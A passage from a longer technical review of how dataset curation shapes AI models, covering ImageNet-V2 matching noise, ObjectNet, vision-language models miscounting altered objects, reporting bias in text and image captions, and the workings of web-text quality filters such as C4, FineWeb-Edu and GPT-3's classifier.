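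This left the roughly 12 points that models lost on the matched version, most of which Engstrom and colleagues traced to noise in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate of the share of a very large group of workers who would have selected it. Most Flickr candidates were poor examples, so a high score of, say, 75% was probably above the true share. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter, so the same score was more likely to be accurate or too low.

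Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Its results match those of a rigged coin, but it is unlikely to land heads on all of the next ten flips.

They also give a simplified formula for the result. Let $p_1(s)$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_F(s)$ the distribution among the Flickr candidates. If both have certain convenient shapes, which two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe, then matching on the votes of $n$ workers produces a collection with the distribution

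$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F(s)$$

In the paper's example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 2. With ten workers, the new collection is then about 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered candidates' share falls to 9%, and it reaches zero only with infinitely many workers.

To test the explanation, they had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas in the Berkeley measurements ImageNet-V2 had scored two points higher than ImageNet. They also reanalysed the Berkeley data, using five votes per picture for the matching and setting the others aside. Those five votes overstated the average selection frequency by two to three points. Using fewer workers for the matching also made the models' loss larger, as expected if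 the explanation is right.

Correcting for the noise reduced the loss in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5, so roughly eight points of the loss came from a difference of less than five points in how readily people recognise the pictures. This weakens one worrying interpretation of ImageNet-V2, that years of competition had produced models that worked only on ImageNet's own test, but it suggests that the models are very sensitive to how typical a picture is. People are less sensitive to this. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the 1,000 categories and found that they were as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones, while every model did worse.

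ImageNet-V2 shows that the filter for agreement made ImageNet's test easier than it would have been without the filter. These results don't prove that training on typical pictures caused the models' weakness. All the models were trained on similar pictures, and a test with more hard cases lowers the average score whatever a model was trained on.

### Photographs taken to order

ImageNet-V2 still relied on pictures that people had chosen to put on Flickr. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this with *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 images. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and what angle to photograph it from, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories that overlap with ImageNet's than they did on ImageNet.

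ObjectNet overcorrects by design, showing objects in unusual positions and places, such as chairs on their sides in bathrooms. Like ImageNet, it is not a random sample of the world, so the size of the drop in accuracy does not measure how badly a model would do in an ordinary house. Ali Borji (2020) pointed out that many of the photographs contain other objects, and recovered part of the lost accuracy by cropping them to the labeled object. ImageNet had the same problem of pictures that showed several things but had only one label.

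Models trained on larger and more varied collections soon did much better. Radford and colleagues compared a version of CLIP with an older network, ResNet-101. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures that people had chosen to post. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, because a much bigger curated collection and a different way of training seem to have been enough for a model to cope with oddly placed chairs without raw experience.

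### Familiar objects with an extra part

By 2025, the leading systems no longer had much trouble with ordinary photographs of ordinary objects. These systems were vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Researchers have altered familiar objects to test whether such models rely on the picture or on what is usually true.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, started with 100 well-known animals. An image generator drew each animal from the side and then added one leg. After discarding unclear pictures, the researchers had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added stripes to shoe logos, changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, removed or swapped pieces on chessboards, and gave game boards an extra row or column. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

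Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals they were right 2% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number of legs. Their average accuracy across all seven types of picture was 17%. One type, yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, raises this average because guessing gives 50%. The average for the other six is about 11%.

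These errors may not come from curation. A dog with five legs is about as rare in the street as in a photo collection, so a learner with only raw experience might also come to expect four. The altered animals show that models rely heavily on learned expectations, but not that human selection taught them the wrong ones. Vo and colleagues also ran a test that required no prior knowledge of the world, using invented grids in which the number of dots per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. Asked about the odd cell, models were right 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong counts fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Part of the trouble is therefore a general tendency to complete patterns, whatever their source.

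The models may also have the right information and fail to use it. In LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, one component turns the picture into numbers and another produces the answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those numbers, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged ones. Traces that the image generator left when it added a leg may have helped the classifier, but it did about as well on crops that showed only the lower half of the picture.

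Telling models to answer only from what is visible raised the average by only about two points, and asking them to double-check raised it by about three. Removing the background helped far more, bringing the average to 38%. Training for the task helped most with legs. Moondream, a model with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), learned to mark each object it counts with a point on the image, and it got 74% of the altered animals right. This makes it hard to blame the training pictures alone, since a model that also learned from curated data can do much better if its training requires it to locate each leg.

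Newer models have improved unevenly. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, it averaged 31% across all seven types. It was right about 85% of the altered chessboards but only 5% of the altered animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for GPT-5 on a different set of altered pictures. The model counted correctly 15% of the time and gave the usual answer 84.5% of the time, but it answered 85% of the questions about industrial images correctly. On altered medical images it was right 31.5% of the time. These errors are more troubling because the unusual feature is often the reason for taking a medical image. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) went beyond counting, with pictures such as blue bananas and mice hunting cats. It tested models up to GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even strong models frequently reverted to the common-sense answer.

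The test with the best controls, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), also covers newer models. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so that errors would not simply reflect difficulty with counting. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When people saw each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

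The difference between 2% and an average of 49.5% does not measure progress, because the two tests are not comparable. Alzahrani and colleagues used four-option questions, which can be guessed correctly a quarter of the time, and many of their alterations are larger than one extra leg. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. The main results also leave out the step-by-step reasoning that many current models can do before answering. Switching it on in four open models raised their average on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, but the researchers did not try this with the two commercial models.

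Model size has no consistent effect. Among the open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger ones gave the usual answer more often. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models gave it less often in most families of newer models, with Google's Gemma 3 as the exception.

Models gave the normal number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of cases) than when the picture showed extra parts (22% to 36%). A missing leg is also more realistic than an extra one, since dogs do lose legs and a sofa can hide one from the camera, while hardly any dog grows a fifth. However, all of CounterCount's pictures are synthetic, and whether the same models would miscount the legs of a real three-legged dog in a photograph has yet to be tested.

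## Reporting bias: what people leave out when they describe the world

The caption "Miso has claimed my chair" leaves out that Miso has four legs and that she is on the chair. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people write them down. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only 1.9 million. People also wrote that somebody "was late" fifteen times as often as they wrote that somebody "was on time".

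For some events, official figures can be compared with how often the web text mentions them. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Per crash, plane crashes received roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as motorcycle crashes. The ratio is rough because the crash figures cover one country in a single year, while the text covers whatever people had put online.

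### Why helpful speakers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by following unspoken rules, which he called maxims. His maxim of quantity tells speakers to be as informative as necessary and no more. Listeners rely on this, so stating the obvious can mislead them. If someone mentions "a man with two legs", listeners will wonder why the speaker brought up the legs, and may suspect that the other men in the story have fewer.

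Gordon and Van Durme added that people talk about what interests them, so how often something is reported does not depend only on how rare it is. Reports of a forest fire mention the houses that burned down but seldom the chipmunks that died. A scratch on someone's left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anybody writes about it. Common things can also still be mentioned more often than rare ones. "Brown hair" occurred more often than "red hair" in the web text, though red hair was mentioned far more than its rarity would suggest.

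Developers can restore documents that a quality filter removed if they kept them, but they can't restore a sentence about Miso's four legs that nobody wrote. Chemists' failure to publish experiments that didn't work is a different kind of omission, because readers can't guess those results but already know how many legs a cat has. Reporting bias isn't a form of lying either, since every one of those sentences about murder could be true. The error arises only when someone takes the number of mentions for the number of events. Human readers rarely make that mistake about breathing because they knew about it before they could read, but a language model has no such prior knowledge.

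### The colour of bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A program that estimated the colour of bananas by counting these phrases would wrongly conclude that bananas are typically green. To see how general the problem is, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how often each of 521 everyday objects appears in each of eleven colours. The ratings record what people think is typical, which may differ from the actual frequency of each colour, since many bananas are green because they are still on the plant.

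For an object $o$ and a colour $c$, the estimate from counting is

$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\phi(c, o)}{\sum_{c'} \phi(c', o)}$$

where $\phi(c,o)$ is the number of times the colour word comes directly before the object's name, and the sum runs over all eleven colours. Writers put a colour word before the names of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, about 20% of the time. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, they did so less than 6% of the time, as Grice would have expected. The most frequent colour word matched people's choice for only 44% of those single-colour objects. The text-only language models that Paik and colleagues tested did no better, with the best at 43%.

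A year earlier, Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had repeated several of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than word counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated the frequency of rare ones, and their estimates for dying were even higher than those from word counts. Across all the actions, the models' scores were further from real frequencies than the raw counts were, though a model's score for a word isn't meant to estimate how often something happens. When prompted with a man turning on a tap, one version of GPT-2 produced a continuation in which water gushed out of the sink and, under a different setting, one in which the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

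Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, neither trained on images, on the colour questions. Given five worked examples, the largest versions gave the right colour for 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects, respectively, compared with 20% for the smallest GPT-3. As GPT-3 increased in size, its answers at first matched the word counts more closely, but the largest version's answers moved away from the counts and towards people's judgements.

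By 2025, models often made the opposite mistake. Those tested by Vo and colleagues, which had learned from pictures as well as text, described five-legged animals as having the usual four legs. These models have clearly learned what is usual, although people seldom write it down. A model can therefore learn much of what writers leave out about the simple properties of familiar things.

### How a model can learn what nobody states

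Gordon and Van Durme listed several ways people reveal facts they don't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A complaint about not having slept in days implies that people normally sleep at least daily. In 2012, Gordon and Schubert used textual patterns like these to estimate how often people do ordinary things, such as eating a sandwich or getting married.

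It is less clear that models got better at colours by drawing such inferences. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the word counts included only colours directly before a noun, so the large models may have learned from longer passages that state the typical colour outright. Or they may have learned what "most" means, and that writers who mention green bananas don't say that most bananas are green.

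Shwartz and Choi tried to use disappointed expectations directly. They had models choose the likelier outcome of an event, and in one version also scored sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which sound natural only if the opposite was expected. Adding these sentences usually made the models worse at choosing, because they gave too little weight to the word "not". *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models' predictions still do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones, while *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal representations reflect people's judgements of plausibility. As with the five-legged animals, a model may have the information without using it in its answers.

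People who depend on descriptions have similar trouble. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say. Reporting bias can evidently mislead a learner with plenty of experience of the world if it has no experience of the property in question.

### Four things that captions leave out

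A model that connects words with pictures can learn from text alone that "left" is the opposite of "right", but to learn what "left of" looks like, it needs pictures whose captions use the phrase. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that captions rarely include four kinds of information, and that this is why such models are poor at the corresponding kinds of reasoning.

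People often leave out spatial relations when they describe a picture. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would make one animal the point of reference for no reason and leave it unclear whose left is meant. People also leave out time. Under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, nobody adds that the ball will come down afterwards. They leave out numbers because "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them and usually serves just as well. They also don't mention that something is absent unless someone expected it to be there, so no one would normally write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog.

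Kamath and colleagues measured these omissions in LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion images with the text that accompanied them online. They searched the captions for words such as "under", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten, then checked samples of 100 captions by hand to see how often the word described something visible in the picture. In many captions it did not, as in "jeans under $25". They also examined the training text of newer open models, including Molmo, which learned partly from people's spoken descriptions of images. The reported shares of captions that use these words to describe the image are rough estimates, because the word lists were short and the samples small.

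To test the models, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks:

- **Space:** 412 photos of two household objects, one of which is on, under, left of or right of the other.
- **Time:** 200 questions about whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.
- **Counting:** 507 pictures of between two and ten objects of one kind.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [attribute]", only one of them true.

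The table compares the estimated shares of the training text with the scores of two models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on LAION.

| | Share of LAION-2B | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Share of Molmo's text | Molmo 7B-D | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.1% | 26.0% | 2.2% | 87.6% | 25% |
| Time | 0.2% | 59.0% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 50% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 60.0% | 16.8% | 83.8% | 11.1% |
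| Negation | 0.1% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 41.3% | 25% |

People scored 100% on all four tests, and the ten open models trailed them by 54 points on average. The gap was about 64 points for the six versions of OpenCLIP and about 40 for the four newer models, which answer in words. On negation, OpenCLIP did worse than guessing because it ignored the "not" and picked the caption whose attribute best matched the picture, which is the wrong answer.

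The figures only partly support the argument. Relative to guessing, OpenCLIP did best on counting, which is also the most common of the four in its data. But Molmo's training text contains about ten times as much negation as time, and Molmo beats guessing by much more on time than on negation, so how often captions mention something is evidently not all that matters. Some of Molmo's skill at space and counting may also come from coordinates in its training data, which the shares leave out.

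Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million. Kamath and colleagues suggest that OpenCLIP might learn so little from them because it is trained to tell the right caption from the others in the same training step. The words "cat" and "chair" are usually enough for that, even when the caption also says that the cat is under the chair. If so, the problem comes from how the model is trained as much as from what people wrote.

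### More data, bigger models, other languages

Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion pairs. Models that used more computing power were no better at reasoning about space or time. They improved very slightly on negation, where the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. As with the cat photos, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change the proportions within it.

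People who speak other languages might mention different things, so Kamath and colleagues also tested a model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. It scored lower than the ordinary version on three tests and four points higher on negation. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the test measures what one small model learned, not what the translated captions contain.

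### Asking people to state what they would leave out

Their experiment on writers is more convincing. They took 100 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and had people write new captions under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 of the 100 captions contained spatial information, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 something about time. With instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, the numbers were 14, 39, 52 and 44. The pictures were the same, so the difference must come from what people thought they were supposed to say. The original instructions exaggerate the effect for time, because they told people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

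Asking people for one kind of information did little to make them include other kinds. The instructions for Molmo's captions mention counts and positions, and they produced 43 captions with counts but only one about time. Requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the spatial and counting information but added no negation or information about time. When people have to write more, they apparently add more of the kinds of information they would have included anyway.

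It is less certain how much such captions would help a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect them on a large scale, so they further trained an existing model, LLaVA-1.5, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so this tests the effect of a higher proportion of counting examples, not of the captions themselves. Having a model write the captions doesn't avoid the problem either. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and although its instructions asked for counts and positions, it often got them wrong, writing "left of" for things on the right.

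No instruction can make people state everything about a picture, because the list of things missing from it is endless. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, dealt with this by focusing on safety. They assembled 12,118 pictures of hazardous scenes with captions made up entirely of negative statements, for example that a man with an angle grinder wears no face shield and has no fire extinguisher nearby. The captions leave out true but trivial absences, such as that of a basketball. Such captions reduce one kind of omission, but people still have to choose which absences matter.

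### Whether the newest models still have these gaps

The closed models in Kamath and colleagues' study date from 2024, and some had already nearly solved two of the tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on space and 97.0% on time, but 88.2% on counting and only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this came from size and how much from better captions or other training. The extrapolation may well be right for OpenCLIP trained on more of the same captions, but as a forecast of what models in general would be able to do, it fails on space. Even Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3% on that test. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) also found that Qwen2-VL's successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored close to the maximum on the photos of things on and under other things.

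Harder spatial tests still expose large errors, though perhaps not for the reason Kamath and colleagues give. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) showed models computer-generated scenes in which the flat picture suggests the wrong answer half the time. For example, a cube near the camera can look too wide for a gap further back that it would easily fit through. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were right 76% to 86% of the time, and did 18 to 37 points worse where the picture was misleading. When Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and defined each relation, they answered 99% to 100% correctly. They could reason about the relations but didn't get an accurate layout from the picture. More captions containing "behind" might help, but so might training that doesn't involve captions.

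The gap between people and models in reasoning about time depends largely on the question. In *DynaPix* (2026), people who were given only the elapsed time identified a later state of a scene correctly in 83.3% of cases, while the best model scored 27.3%, close to chance. When the question named an event instead of a length of time, people did no better than the models. The human figures come from only 59 items.

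People tend to write down small numbers and call anything larger "a group", so reporting bias would make models better at counting small groups than large ones. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, found this pattern. All nine models in the study were nearly perfect with up to four dots, but on photos of 8 to 80 objects the best got only 52% right. On photos of two to ten objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 74% and Grok 4.5 59%. The pattern could also arise because large groups are harder to count, but Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CountVideoBench*, found signs that difficulty is not the whole explanation. They used videos with between 5 and 50 objects, each number equally often, and no model got more than 27.6% exactly right. Every model gave certain numbers more often than others, and some did well at one of these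 numbers and very badly at the numbers next to it.

Current models still have trouble with negation, in text as well as with images. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured how often models change their answer when a question is negated. On one set of questions about pictures, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 74% of the time. On a set of factual questions without pictures, the rates were lower, at 55% and 66%. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), the text model Llama 3.1 was right on 95.5% of positive prompts and 54.6% of negative ones. The word "not" is common in ordinary prose, so a shortage of negative captions can hardly be the only cause.

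## Quality filters for web text and what their scores measure

After a crawler saves the paragraph about the dripping tap, the paragraph must pass a quality filter, a rule or program that selects web documents for training. Some filtering is necessary. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe most of the text in Common Crawl's archive as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages. But nobody can read billions of pages, so every filter replaces a reader's judgement with a faster test.

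### Votes and punctuation marks

To train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI used pages linked from Reddit, a site where people post links and vote on them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes collecting the pages behind 45 million links that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes. After cleaning, the resulting dataset, WebText, contained just over 8 million documents. A footnote in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes these pages as "curated/filtered by humans" and treats karma as a sign that other users found a link interesting, whether educational or funny. The voters weren't thinking about language models, and a vote for a funny page is little evidence that the page is accurate.

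The tap paragraph would get into such a collection only if somebody on Reddit had linked to its page, and most pages are never linked there. When Raffel and colleagues applied a similar filter to a month of crawled text that they had already cleaned, only about 2 of roughly 750 gigabytes remained.

Raffel and colleagues had cleaned that text, known as C4, with handwritten rules. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop or other closing punctuation mark, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose. Together with the removal of duplicates, these rules cut 6.1 terabytes of English text to 745 gigabytes, about 12% of its original size. The rules reflect the researchers' own idea of what ordinary prose looks like. A home-repair forum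 whose users leave out full stops would lose nearly all its text. Still, models trained on C4 did better than models trained on the unfiltered text in all seven of the researchers' comparisons.

Later researchers chose their rules by experiment. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that C4's punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words into which models divide text) from a partly cleaned crawl. They thought this removed too much text and looked for substitutes. They compared two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which produced better models, on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and used the differences to propose 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models to test each rule and kept the three that raised benchmark scores the most. One of these removes pages on which 12% or fewer of the lines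 end in punctuation. This method treats a page as high quality if pages like it help small models score well on benchmarks.

### Classifiers that learn from trusted text

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise good pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the classifier learned to distinguish a reference set of trusted documents, made up of WebText, Wikipedia and books, from crawled pages that had not been filtered for quality. It then gave each crawled page a score $s$ between 0 and 1. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of this classifier that sorted documents into the right group 91.7% of the time.

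OpenAI did not simply keep the pages with the highest scores. For each page, a program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was greater than $1-s$. With the distribution and setting that Brown and colleagues used, the chance of keeping a page works out as

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{(2-s)^{9}}$$

A page with a score of 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept falls to about 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also a few that looked nothing like the reference set.

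This step and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open dataset, reports that a reconstruction of the filter kept about 6% of pages at GPT-3's setting. The Pile's makers based their cutoff between good and bad pages partly on how much text they needed, and chose a looser setting that kept 24%.

The reference set also counted for more during training. GPT-3 was trained on each part of Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but on less than half of the filtered crawl, so a sentence from Wikipedia had nearly eight times the weight of a sentence from a web page that passed the filter.

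*CCNet* (2019) describes another way to use Wikipedia as a standard. It trains a simple language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and measures each web page's perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. It then divides the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. A page counts as good if a model trained only on Wikipedia predicts its wording well.

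### A language model as the judge

By 2024 a language model could do the rating. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions gave points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and freedom from distractions, but not for accuracy. They also focused on material for younger pupils, because the model might otherwise have given higher scores to highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

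Running a large model on the entire web would cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller one to predict Llama's ratings and used it to score the rest. The filter's scores therefore approximate Llama's ratings of how well a page fits a few researchers' description of a good school text. They kept pages that scored at least 3, because that threshold gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and results on other tests. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

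The gains were large for a change in data alone. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, while one trained on the same amount of FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 57% and the second 46%.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a data-filtering contest in *DataComp-LM*. Entrants choose data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train the same models in the same way, and are judged by the models' results on 53 tasks. For their own entry, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its reference set combined answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers. The team kept the top-scoring tenth of the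 documents that had survived earlier cleaning, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

A model's MMLU score ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier used to filter its training data. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of "only limited value" for picking out good training data. This suggests that the text people consider good differs somewhat from the text that makes a model score well.

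### What developers do now

Developers often treat their filtering methods as trade secrets, so most of the evidence about current practice comes from open projects. These projects still use classifiers and now often combine several. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a programming model whose makers used ready-made classifiers for general text and another for mathematics, and had three language models judge the instruction data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fast classifier trained to give high scores to text like that in a mixture of pages that a language model had rated highly, instructions with answers, real teaching materials and textbook-style text written by models. Such a classifier judges human writing partly by its resemblance to model-written text.

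Researchers are also extending the method to more languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by training a billion-parameter model on the text each one keeps, then ranks the filters by their models' average rank across a set of benchmarks. When the filters kept only 10% of the Arabic text, so little remained that the researchers had to repeat it ten times.

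A classifier can also fail without its makers noticing. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building an Arabic language model, compares three quality classifiers with human labels. On one part of the data, two of them had high accuracy but identified none of the high-quality pages. This can happen when good pages are rare, because a classifier that rejects every page is then nearly always right.

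### What the score means

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier of GPT-3's kind actually measures. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be how common documents like $x$ are in the reference set, and $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ how common they are in the unfiltered pool. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document like $x$ came from the reference set is

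$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

An ideal classifier would give exactly this score. Because $s$ rises with $r$, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio $r$. A page can score high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the rest of the web.

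The table below gives an invented example in which every document in the pool and the reference set resembles one of three: the forum post about the tap, an encyclopaedia article on taps, or a worked solution to an exam question about water pressure. It shows the proportion of each type in the pool and in the reference set. The last two columns show the make-up of the kept set under a loose filter, which keeps the top 25% of the pool, and a strict one, which keeps the top 5%.

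| | Reference set | Pool | Ratio $r$ | Score $s$ | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 25% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| Encyclopaedia article | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.71 | 80% | 0% |
| Exam solution | 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.83 | 20% | 100% |

Forum posts and exam solutions are equally common in the reference set, so the people who assembled it trusted both equally. The forum post still gets by far the lowest score, because forum posts are so common on the web. The strict filter removes the encyclopaedia article even though it is the most typical document in the reference set.

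The kept set is therefore a distorted copy of the reference set. If the filter keeps pages whose ratio is at least some threshold $\tau$, the share of documents like $x$ in the kept set is

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = w(x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]}{r(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]$ is 1 for pages that pass and 0 for the others. Under the loose filter, the weight is 1.6 for encyclopaedia articles, 0.8 for exam solutions and 0 for forum posts.

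Nait Saada and colleagues describe the filter as giving more weight to the part of the reference set that is far from the pool. This is true of which documents pass, but among those, the formula gives the most weight to the ones just above the threshold. Articles outnumber exam solutions by two to one in the reference set and by four to one after the loose filter, because the filter keeps them in the same proportions as on the web. Developers move the kept set towards the most distinctive documents only by raising the threshold.

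Importance weighting, which the section on selection bias explained, would instead give each page in the pool a weight of $r$. The weighted pool would then match the reference set's mix exactly, with a quarter forum posts, half articles and a quarter exam solutions.

Real classifiers also pick up accidental differences. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of questions with answers written by language models, as the reference set, the classifier gave higher scores to short documents because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages.

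### Better test scores, worse prediction of the reference set

If filtering worked by making the training data more like the reference set, a model trained on filtered data should get better at predicting the reference set. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered versions of RedPajama-V2, a very large collection of web text. They used five reference sets and several levels of filter strictness.

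Scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filtering lowered the score, probably because the kept pages were too specialised. But in four of the five cases, the models' error in predicting the reference set (the loss) first fell and then rose as the filter tightened. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Both measures kept improving only when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself.

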